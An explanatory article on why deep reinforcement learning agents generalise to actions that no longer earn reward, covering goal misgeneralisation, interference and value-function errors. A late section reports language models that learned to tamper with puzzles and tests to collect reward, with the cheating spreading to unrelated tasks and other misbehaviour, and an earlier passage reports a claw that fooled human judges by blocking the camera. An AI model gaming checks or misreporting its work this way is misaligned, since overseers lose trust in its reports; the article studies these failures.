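# How generalisation in the policy and the value function leads deep reinforcement learning agents to actions that no longer earn reward

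## What does it mean for a learned action to stop earning reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent stores what it has learned in neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable parameters. Uses of reinforcement learning include controlling the flight of stratospheric balloons, managing power grids and tuning language models to human preferences, according to *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2024).

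Because the agent uses the same parameters in every situation, training in one situation also changes what it does in others, including ones it has never encountered. This is usually an advantage, but it also means that an agent can keep taking an action that earned reward in training when that action now earns little, nothing or a penalty. The learned policy, which gives the probability of each action, and the learned value function, which predicts future reward, can both cause this.

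### An agent in a corridor

Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells, with a coin in cell 5. At each step the agent observes its state, which here is the number of its cell, and takes one of two actions, left or right. If it goes left from cell 1, it hits the wall and stays where it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering cell 5, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step.

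The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) per step:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The policy, π(a|s), is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The value V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows its policy from there. Q(s,a) is the return to expect if it first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. The difference between them, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action: how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state. For a policy that always goes right, with γ = 0.9, the corridor has these values:

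| Cell | V(s) | Q(s, right) | Q(s, left) | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | −0.073 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.656 | −0.154 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.810 | −0.190 |

The choice of γ affects whether the values guide the agent towards the coin. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, works through a very similar world with three settings of γ. With γ = 0, only the last step before the coin has any value, so an agent further back has no reason to prefer either direction. With γ = 1, a detour doesn't reduce the return, since the agent can always come back for the coin, so the values again don't favour either direction. A setting such as 0.9 favours the shortest path.

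### Three update rules

The table shows the true values, which the agent does not know. The agent starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them from experience, mostly through three update rules.

The temporal-difference update trains V. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r,

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

which moves the old estimate a fraction η of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The target therefore contains an estimate itself, a practice known as bootstrapping. Suppose that all estimates start at 0 and η is 0.5. On the first walk to the coin only V(4) changes, to 0.5. On the second walk V(3) rises to 0.225, purely because V(4) is no longer 0, and V(4) rises to 0.75. Value spreads backwards from the coin, one cell per walk, and any error in a later estimate spreads backwards in the same way.

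Q-learning does the same for actions:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), assumes that the agent will next take the action a′ with the highest estimated value. The maximum is over all available actions, including those the agent has never tried in s′. There is no separate policy to train, because the agent takes the action with the highest Q, apart from some random moves to explore.

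The policy-gradient update leaves values aside and adjusts the parameters θ of the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α A(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s)

Here α is the step size, and ∇ log π(a|s) is a direction of parameter change that makes action a more probable in state s. The update therefore makes an action more probable when its advantage is positive and less probable when the advantage is negative.

An actor-critic agent estimates that advantage with a second learned function. The policy is called the actor and the value function the critic, and the two are trained together. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far one update can change the policy. In PPO, the critic influences the actor only during training, and afterwards the actor alone determines the agent's actions. In Q-learning, the agent chooses actions directly from the value function's estimates,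 so a wrong estimate can immediately lead to a wrong action.

### Tables and networks

In a corridor of five cells, the agent can keep its estimates in a table with one entry for each state or each state-action pair. Each update changes one entry. If someone extends the corridor to ten cells, the entry for cell 8 keeps its initial value, usually 0, until the agent visits that cell. A policy stored as a table likewise keeps its initial probabilities of moving the agent left or right from there.

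Tables are practical only for small problems. They also waste data, as Soemers and colleagues point out, because nothing learned about one state-action pair carries over to a closely related one. Function approximation removes both limits by computing the output from features of the state, using a formula with shared parameters. A neural network is one such formula. It returns a number for any input, even one it was not trained on, and parameters fitted to other inputs determine that number.

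A linear value function, V(x) = wx + b, is enough to show the effect. Here x is the cell number, and w and b are fitted to the four true values in the table. The best fit is roughly V(x) = 0.09x + 0.63. In cell 8 of the longer corridor it gives about 1.36, which is more than any return the agent can obtain, since the coin gives a reward of 1. If the coin is now in cell 2, an agent that walks right from cell 8 earns no reward.

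Updates also spread to other cells. A temporal-difference update in cell 4 that raises V(4) by 17 units raises V(8) by 33, because the slope w multiplies a larger x. Deep networks are nonlinear, so how far an update spreads, and in which direction, depends on the architecture and on which features the training data made useful. But updates always spread to some extent, and deep reinforcement learning depends on this. If the coin had been in cell 10, going right from cell 8 would have been correct, and the agent with the table would have had to learn it from scratch.

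Murphy notes that Q-learning may also diverge when an approximation replaces its table of action values, whereas policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many kinds of policy.

### How an action comes to pay nothing

A learned action can stop earning reward because the agent meets states unlike those it trained on, such as a level where the coin has moved, the corridor is longer or the walls are a different colour. The policy still gives an action and the value function still gives a prediction, both by generalising from other states. In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents that had always found the coin at the right-hand end of a level ran to that end even when the coin was elsewhere.

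A learned action can stop earning reward even if nobody changes the environment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a small grid world in which an agent earns reward by chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are left, and the environment never resets. While the agent was bad at chopping, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave trees standing when few remained. The agent's own improvement had taken it into states it had not experienced before. In a variant where trees could not regrow once all of them were gone, the agent never recovered.

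The action can also be new even when the state is familiar. Suppose we add a third action to the corridor, a jump, and the agent has never jumped from cell 3. A Q-network still outputs a value for the jump, and if that value is higher than the value of walking right, the agent jumps. If the agent is acting in the environment, the rewards it receives will soon reveal the mistake. In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, it cannot try the jump, so the inflated value stays in the training targets of other states. Researchers call such mistakes extrapolation error. Strictly speaking, the jump never earned any reward, and the agent only predicted that it would, based on other actions.

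Finally, the designers can change what earns reward partway through training. For example, they train the agent to fetch the coin on the right, then put the reward on the left. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of change with PPO agents in small mazes. An agent earned 1 for reaching an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents had one training stage of 3 million steps, and another 96 also had a second stage with its own goal object. Brown and Young then put each agent into mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and counted how often it reached each object first over 100 episodes per pair.

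The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. After the second stage, agents still favoured the colours and shapes of the first goal, even when the second goal shared neither. The tests used mazes unlike those in training, so they show a leftover preference rather than a failure to learn the second task. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, though the number of different training sequences partly makes up for this.

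The three routes can occur together in one agent. An agent may keep a preference from an earlier reward that doesn't show in the mazes of its latest training but affects its actions in a new maze.

### Wrong behaviour under a right reward

In the corridor, the agent receives a reward of 1 for the coin and 0 for anything else, exactly as the designer intended. An agent can do badly even when the reward is as intended, either competently or incompetently. Shah and colleagues show both with a single agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

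When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is a capability failure, meaning that the agent no longer does anything sensible outside its training distribution. When they left the view alone and replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it past all obstacles and incurred repeated penalties, even though its observations included its past rewards. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy that went with reward in training (here, following the partner) but no longer does. It can earn less reward than incompetence. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned the agent a total of 0 or 1, while competently following the partner took its total well below zero.

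Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour be consistent with some goal other than the intended one, and that the agent have the abilities the intended goal calls for. An agent can meet both conditions even if its network does not represent any goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) offers a more formal test. It compares how probable the agent's path τ is under two explanations. The probability p_agt(τ) is averaged over agents that each pursue some reward function, and p_dev(τ) is averaged over "devices", which are policies with no such aim. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is larger on average. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably walked to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy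 that had memorised one path and got stuck when its starting point moved. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers have to diagnose goal misgeneralisation by watching what the agent does.

Training can miss such a proxy because pursuing it loses so little reward during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training, which aims to maximise average return, is vulnerable to goal misgeneralisation when situations that separate the proxy from the true goal are rare enough. For example, if the corridor agent starts in the middle cell and the coin is at the left end once in a thousand episodes, a policy that always goes right loses 0.1% of the achievable return.

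A badly specified reward is a different fault, because the unwanted action still earns reward. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match the designer's actual preferences. They describe a simulated claw that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball. Human judges gave the reward based on a camera image. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, so the judges rewarded it.

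In practice, the agent's score on the given reward is therefore how to tell the cases apart, as Langosco and colleagues note. Unwanted behaviour scores well when the reward is misspecified, and badly in goal misgeneralisation or a capability failure. A better reward function would have helped in the claw example, but the reward in the corridor needed no correction. The faults can also occur together, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* describes designers specifying the goal imperfectly and the agent then generalising badly from what it learned.

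## How does the policy carry a rewarded action into situations where it earns nothing?

An update that makes an action more probable in one state usually changes the action's probability in other states too. For a small update, a short formula gives the size of that change.

### One update, two states

Let f(s′) be a score for how strongly the policy favours an action in state s′. If there are only two actions, a convenient score is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability to the alternative's. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of 5 to a probability of 0.993.

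Suppose the agent takes action a in state s. The policy-gradient update then changes the parameters by α A(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s). To first order, meaning that we ignore effects that matter only for large steps, the score in s′ changes by

Δf(s′) ≈ α A(s,a) [∇f(s′) · ∇ log π(a|s)]

The step size α and the advantage A(s,a) scale the change, and a negative advantage reverses its sign. Neither depends on s′, so only the dot product in brackets makes the update affect some states more than others. ∇ log π(a|s) lists how much each parameter would raise the log-probability of the action in s, and ∇f(s′) does the same for the score in s′. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large and positive if the same parameters raise both, and negative if the parameters that raise one mostly lower the other. In a table, the two states share no parameters, so the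 dot product is zero and the policy in s′ does not change.

The formula does not include the reward available in s′, so a reward in s can make an action more probable in s′ even if the action earns nothing there. The agent can correct this only by training in s′ or in other states that share the relevant parameters with it.

Researchers call this spread between states interference, and *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) equates it, to first order, with gradient alignment. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020), positive interference means that learning in one place also helps in the other. The second gradient in the formula above is that of a score, not of the agent's performance, so a positive dot product with a positive advantage means only that the action becomes more probable in s′, whether or not that helps.

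In *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning*, Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani (2021) derived a formula of this kind for REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that uses the return where the formula above uses the advantage. It assumes a very wide network and very small steps. They also chose states in which they already knew what the agent should do and used the formula in reverse to calculate which returns would produce the desired action probabilities there. They then added those states and returns to the training data.

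For ordinary networks the formula is only approximate, partly because common optimisers adjust the step for each parameter and carry over momentum from earlier steps. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) therefore measured directly how updates spread between states. They took one optimisation step on each of many recorded transitions and measured how the network's output changed in the other states. They computed the approximate rank of the resulting matrix, which is high if each update affects only its own state, as in a table, and low if updates affect many states in the same way.

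On the Procgen benchmark, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, policy networks had the lowest rank early in training, and a value network that shared no parameters with the policy had the highest. Updates therefore spread further between states in the policy than in the value network, at least early on. Lyle and colleagues regard this as mostly an advantage, since an agent can't handle new levels without it. They measured the spread only between states from the training levels, so their result doesn't show which features of a state lead the policy to repeat an action where it earns nothing.

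### Why the location can outweigh the coin

A two-parameter policy is enough to show how a feature can do this. Suppose the agent meets an object and either approaches it or leaves. A location feature is 3 if the object is in the usual place and 0 otherwise. A coin feature is 1 if the object is a coin and 0 otherwise. In training, every object is a coin in the usual place, so the agent always observes x = (3, 1). The log-odds of approaching are w·x, and the weights w start at (0, 0).

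If p is the current probability of approaching, the gradient of log π is (1 − p)x for approaching and −px for leaving. Approaching earns the reward and has a positive advantage, while leaving has a negative one, so updates from either action move w in the direction of x and keep the weights in the ratio 3 to 1.

On the first approach, with α = 0.1, an advantage of 1 and p = 0.5, w moves to (0.15, 0.05). The log-odds in the training state rise to 0.5, of which the location contributes 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 and the coin 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. The location contributes 9 times as much as the coin, although its feature is only 3 times as large. A feature's size counts twice because a larger feature makes its weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight when the policy computes the score.

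If training continues until the log-odds reach 5, the weights are (1.5, 0.5) and the policy behaves as follows:

| Object | x | Log-odds of approaching | Probability of approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the usual place (training) | (3, 1) | 5.0 | 0.993 |
| Usual place, no coin | (3, 0) | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| Coin elsewhere | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The agent goes to the usual place almost as reliably without the coin as with it, and when the coin is elsewhere, it does not do much better than chance. The designer rewarded only the coin, but the coin was always in the usual place during training, so rewarding the agent for reaching that place would have produced exactly the same updates.

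More training of the same kind doesn't help much. At log-odds of 10, the agent would approach a coin elsewhere with probability 0.73, but the empty usual place with probability 0.9999. Learning also slows, because the factor 1 − p shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable. At p = 0.993, an approach changes the weights about 75 times less than the first one did, even if the advantage is still 1.

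Brown and Young use a model with the same structure to predict their maze agents' preferences. In it, the log-odds that an agent reaches an object are linear in the object's colours and shapes, and training on one goal raises the value of other objects in proportion to their similarity to that goal. A "saliency matrix" determines which features count most towards similarity. If we set its values to 3 for location and 1 for coin, and stop training at log-odds of 5, their formula assigns 4.5 to the location and 0.5 to the coin, as in the table.

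The model had 57 fitted parameters, shared across 298 agents whose networks had 4.8 million each. It predicted the agents' choices better than the simpler alternatives tested. One alternative left out effects between features, and it did worse because training on one colour or shape sometimes changed the value of another. So a real network's policy can behave much like the two-weight example, at least when the objects differ only in colour and shape. The model may fail when a goal depends on a combination of features.

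### Cheese, gems and keys

In experiments with deep networks, nobody sets the feature sizes in advance. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated levels in three modified Procgen games, then used new levels to test which features the agents would follow.

In the first, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The mazes differed from level to level, but during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the top right corner. It could still find its way through new mazes, so it had not just memorised a sequence of moves.

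In further training runs, the cheese appeared at random within a region around the corner, so the corner was only an imperfect guide to where it was. Agents found relocated cheese more often as the region grew, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

In the second maze experiment, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which was in a different place each time so that the agent could not rely on location. In the test, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could follow either the colour or the shape of its former goal. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Following colour or shape would have earned the same reward in training, so the preference must have come from the network, the training algorithm or the way the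 game presented the objects.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking each game image before the agent receives it made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. Some choices in the original test may therefore have been between a visible gem and an invisible line. The researchers built a simpler version with small mazes and objects that were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference.

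When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line. An image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and all of these work equally well in training. An agent that uses mainly the green channel will also go to a green line, which looks like a preference for shape.

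To check this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared each agent's preference between a green and a red line with its preference between the yellow gem and a red line. One preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other, so the colour channel is a large part of the explanation but not all of it. They could not fully explain some of the outliers.

The two-weight policy shows how a random seed could have such an effect. If the weights start at w = (−1, 3) instead of (0, 0), the log-odds in the training state are still 0, since −1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 0, and training again adds (1.5, 0.5). The agent ends with weights of (0.5, 3.5) and the same log-odds of 5 in training, so the designer couldn't tell it from the first agent by training performance. But it now approaches a coin elsewhere with a probability of 0.97 and the empty usual place with a probability of 0.82.

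This makes it hard to state a general rule about which feature an agent will generalise by. Brown and Young's agents were also convolutional networks trained with PPO in mazes, but they generalised more by shape than by colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the known biases of convolutional networks, while Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the preference for colour in their agents largely to colour channels. In both cases the preference depended on details that the designer would probably not have considered when choosing the reward.

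The third game, Keys and Chests, involves a different kind of proxy. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses one key to open each chest, which earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent then routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the edge of the screen.

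Picking up a key never earned a reward itself. But in training there were too few keys to open every chest, so each key the agent picked up let it open another one, which led to a higher return and gave the action a positive advantage. The policy-gradient update made the action more probable without recording why the return was higher. In the test, picking up surplus keys only wasted the agent's time.

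### When a proxy takes over

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn abilities that also work elsewhere. Otherwise the agent tends to memorise sequences of actions and simply fails in the new environment. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but correlate with it much less, or not at all, in the new environment.

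Langosco and colleagues emphasise that these conditions are not sufficient. The conditions hold for almost any realistic task, since such tasks need varied training and contain many proxies. In the coin example, both would also hold for the agent that started from w = (−1, 3), which responds more strongly to the coin than to the place. Whether an agent learns a proxy depends on which features the network and the training algorithm favour. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that they encounter more often, such as keys in a game where the agent can rarely open a chest.

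A formal test that distinguishes agents from devices is meant to determine whether a policy is really pursuing a proxy. In this test, an agent heads for one particular square, with some random moves, while a device observes only the type of cell in front of it and looks up an action for that type. The test used scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid, not the trained agents from the maze games.

With these definitions, the test distinguished the policy that walked to the old goal from the one that had memorised a path. But the result depends on which goals and devices the researcher includes and the prior probability assigned to each. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible goals for a complex environment, and that systems of several agents don't fit the scheme well. The test therefore shows that the definition can separate clear cases. The evidence that the maze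 agents were pursuing the corner or the colour yellow still comes from their behaviour in the test mazes, and this test doesn't add to it.

### The comparison with supervised learning

This problem may not be specific to reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, classifiers have long relied on features that merely accompany the right answer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention a classifier that labelled skin lesions as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. They accept that some such failures can count as goal misgeneralisation, and Langosco and colleagues also note the resemblance between the two.

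The objection is largely right about the cause. The update for the coin example is the one for logistic regression, a standard classification method, multiplied by the advantage. A classifier trained on the same two features would also learn to rely mostly on location. The comparison fits Keys and Chests less well, since no label marked a key as correct and the agent learned to collect keys because of what they allowed it to do later.

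Langosco and colleagues reply that the consequences differ. A classifier that relies on the ruler gives one wrong answer per photograph. An agent that pursues a proxy takes a series of actions, each of which affects the states it encounters next. It can also use everything it has learned to overcome obstacles. They argue that such an agent could reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent causes harm only by accident.

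Their own experiments support only part of this reply. The maze agents used their abilities to reach the wrong place, but at worst they missed a reward. Shah and colleagues' agent that followed a misleading partner is better evidence, because by following competently it incurred repeated penalties that it would mostly have avoided by moving at random.

The agent's actions also determine its training data, whereas a classifier receives the same labelled examples whatever it predicts. If the agent learns early on to walk to the usual place, it will rarely visit other places and so rarely get the chance to learn that a coin there is worth just as much.

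### Habits that spread in language models

In reinforcement learning for language models, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the model's next piece of text. Since one network answers every prompt, rewarding its answers to some prompts can also change its answers to others.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fairly direct case. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful language, and this reward turned out to favour metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers mentioning goblins or gremlins tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of the creatures became more frequent under that prompt during training, they also became more frequent without it, by nearly the same proportion.

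For a rare word, equal proportional increases in frequency are almost equal increases in log-odds. Training had therefore changed the policy about as much for prompts where the habit earned nothing as for those where it earned a reward. The habit remained much more common under the Nerdy prompt because it had started out more common there. That prompt accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

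Reinforcement learning was probably not the only cause. OpenAI also reused its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can spread a habit by imitation. Many examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained the creatures. To fix the problem in training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, so we can't tell from the outcome how much the reward and the data each contributed. The reward was also flawed, since nobody had intended it to encourage goblins.

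Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task, is a more serious concern. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and rewarded them when a test program accepted the answer. The models could also tamper with the puzzle or the test. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly with reinforcement learning. For the models that had not cheated, Khalifa and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning them on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of these models then cheated in over 96% of cases after reinforcement learning, though another of similar size almost never did.

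Khalifa and colleagues also report that the cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of programming problems that was not part of this training, where the models had never received a reward for cheating. Generalisation explains only this spread to new problems, because the cheating itself began with examples of cheating and a reward that cheating could obtain.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned reward hacking in coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute used openly available models to reproduce this result. They trained four models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one setting, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In another, the models had first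 learned about the loopholes from some 70,000 artificial documents. For comparison, they also trained models in the same way with the loopholes closed.

In the first setting, all four models learned to exploit the loopholes in most runs. Some then misbehaved in tests that were unrelated to programming and offered no reward for it, but the results varied by test and model. In the setting with documents, one version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved in 65% of cases in the Frame Colleague test, but in at most 5.5% of cases in the three other tests with published rates. Neither of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models learned the exploits from documents alone. When the researchers combined documents and prompt, the larger GPT-OSS model became less likely to misbehave than its comparison models.

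The documents complicate the interpretation because they alone raised the rate of misbehaviour in two of the four models, before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues also hand-picked most of the model versions they tested, choosing the point where reward hacking had just peaked. The comparison with closed loopholes is therefore the best evidence that rewarded exploits contributed to the misbehaviour, and it shows a clear increase only for some models and tests.

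In the maze experiments, the agent learned the wrong thing from a correct reward. The reward in the coding experiments was itself wrong, because the agent earned it for passing the tests by any means. If the agent had earned reward only for solving the problems, the exploits would have had no positive advantage for the policy to carry into other situations.

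## How does the value function come to promise reward in states that have none?

Updates to a value function spread between states much as updates to a policy do. But value estimates are also training targets for other value estimates, so an error that reaches one state can then spread to the states that lead to it.

### From one state to the rest

Suppose the value function is a network with parameters w. After a step from state s to state n with reward r, the temporal-difference update changes the parameters by

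Δw = η δ ∇V(s), where δ = r + γV(n) − V(s)

Here η is the step size, and δ, the temporal-difference error, is the gap between the target and the old estimate. To first order, the estimate in any other state s′ then changes by

ΔV(s′) ≈ η δ [∇V(s′) · ∇V(s)]

This formula has the same form as the one for the policy, so a rewarding step in s can raise V(s′) even if no reward ever follows s′. For the linear value function in the corridor, the gradient is (x, 1), which gives the increases of 17 and 33 units in cells 4 and 8 mentioned earlier.

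Bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states. If V(s′) is too high by an amount e, the target for the state one step before s′ is too high by γe, and the target for the state before that by γ²e. Ten steps before s′, 35% of the error remains with γ = 0.9, and 90% with γ = 0.99. Policy updates don't spread errors this way, because they don't use the action probabilities in one state as a target for those in another.

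In an actor-critic agent, the error can then affect the policy. The simplest estimate of an action's advantage is δ. If V(s) is right and V(s′) is too high by e, the estimated advantage of a step from s to s′ is too high by γe, and the policy-gradient update makes that step more probable.

Monte Carlo regression, an alternative to bootstrapping, trains V(s) towards the return G that the agent obtained from s, so its target contains no value estimate. Its updates still spread through the same dot product.

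### Two cells on either side of a wall

Imagine a long corridor bent round so that its two ends lie side by side with a wall between them. We number the cells by how many steps they are from the goal. Cell 1 is next to the goal, and cell 20 is right behind the wall from cell 1 but 20 steps from the goal by the only real path. To keep the arithmetic short, let the value of a cell be γ to the power of its path length, with γ = 0.9. (The table for the straight corridor did not discount the final step, so its values were slightly higher.)

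Cell 1 is then worth 0.9 and cell 20 is worth 0.12. If the value function receives only map coordinates, it gets nearly the same input for both. An approximator that can only output the same value for both minimises squared error by outputting their average, 0.51.

An agent in cell 19 can expect a return of 0.135 if it keeps to the path. But going back to cell 20 now appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.51 = 0.46, so it goes back. In cell 20, walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is and also appears to be worth 0.46. Returning to cell 19 appears to be worth only 0.12, so the agent keeps walking into the wall and earns no reward.

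So far the approximator has averaged two true values. A Q-learning agent has to use its own estimates instead, and this makes the error worse. Suppose recorded steps train all cells equally often, and call the shared estimate of the two end cells v. The target for cell 1 is 0.9, since the next step reaches the goal. The target for cell 20 is 0.9v, since its best next state appears to be cell 20 itself. The shared estimate settles at the average of the two targets, v = (0.9 + 0.9v)/2, which gives v = 0.82. The other cells have entries of their own in a table, but their targets now depend on v:

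| Cell (steps to goal) | True value | Estimate after Q-learning | Return the agent then obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.317 | 0.349 |
| 11 | 0.314 | 0.317 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.135 | 0.736 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.818 | 0 |

Because the two end cells have the same value estimate, the agent walks to whichever is nearer. A shared estimate between just two cells is therefore enough to send the agent to the wall from half of the corridor.

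If the agent learns while it acts, every step into the wall pulls v down towards 0.9v, and eventually the agent leaves. But these updates also lower the estimate for cell 1, and the next visit to cell 1 raises the estimate for cell 20 again. An offline agent doesn't get this partial correction.

### Estimates that run away

The estimates in the wall example settle, though on wrong values. In 1995, Boyan and Moore showed in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that estimates may never settle. They worked with costs instead of rewards, so an estimated cost that is too low is equivalent to a value that is too high.

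Their procedure started from a sample of states and a model of the world. For each state, it added the cost of each possible step to the estimated cost from the state that step led to, and took the lowest total. It then fitted a smooth function to these totals and repeated the process. In the simplest world, the agent crossed a square in short steps towards a goal in the upper right corner. The true cost of reaching the goal formed a sloping plane, which all the functions they tried there could represent.

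Linear regression took more than 500 rounds to find that plane. Quadratic regression always fitted the training points more closely, but it never converged. The quadratic surface had to be flat in the middle of the square and bend down towards the goal, so it came out too low in the opposite corner. In the next round, moving away from the goal therefore appeared to reduce an agent's costs, and this lowered the estimates in that corner again. Boyan and Moore call the final policy "anti-optimal".

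On a task with two puddles that carried a penalty for crossing, a method that fits each point from its neighbours diverged every time, although it could represent the true value function almost perfectly. A neural network with 80 hidden units also diverged on this task, and on another in which a car has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the opposite one. An approximator that can represent the right answer may still fail to learn it, because training first goes through many intermediate estimates that the approximator may fit badly.

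Boyan and Moore also trained the same approximators on different targets. They simulated complete runs to the goal and trained only on states whose cost they had confirmed this way. This produced near-optimal policies in every combination of world and approximator they had tested. The method changed both the targets and the choice of training states, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed, but it does rule out the approximators alone as the cause. The method needs a simulator, and Boyan and Moore restricted it to worlds without chance events.

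Some approximators can't diverge in this way. *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* proves convergence for a class that includes k-nearest-neighbour, which averages the values of the k most similar known states. Roughly, averaging never enlarges the difference between two sets of estimates, and discounting shrinks it, so repeated updates must converge. However, the approximator in the wall example also averages, and it converges to a value of 0.82 for a cell where the agent earns nothing. Boyan and Moore call such an outcome bad convergence.

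### Values that leak through walls

In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) trained networks to predict the return of an agent that wandered at random through simulated rooms. The agent did not use these predictions to choose actions, so any error had to come from learning the values. One map had two separate rooms with a reward zone only in the lower one, so every position in the upper room had a true value of exactly 0.

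The networks learned from 100 recorded walks of up to 2,000 steps each, with γ = 0.99. Penedones and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with near-exact values from 1,000 simulated walks at each point of a grid. Both Monte Carlo and temporal-difference training left errors at the wall, where the true value jumps but the network's output changes smoothly. The errors stayed close to the wall with Monte Carlo training, but temporal-difference training spread them far into the upper room, where the network predicted reward that no walk from there could reach.

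They also derived how far such an error spreads in a simple case. Take a row of states 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no reward anywhere, and fix the estimate in state 0 at some α above 0, as if value had leaked in from behind a wall. From every other state, the agent steps away from the wall with probability p, which is below 0.5, and towards it with probability q = 1 − p. Temporal-difference learning settles when each estimate equals the discounted average of its neighbours:

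V(s) = γ[pV(s+1) + qV(s−1)]

The only solution that stays bounded is

V(s) = αρˢ, where ρ = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ)

The error therefore shrinks by the same factor ρ with every step away from the wall. With p = 0.4, ρ is 0.73 for γ = 0.9 and 0.96 for γ = 0.99. Ten steps from the wall, about 5% of the error remains for γ = 0.9 and 64% for γ = 0.99. Monte Carlo training would give a value of 0 in every state except state 0, because every observed return is 0.

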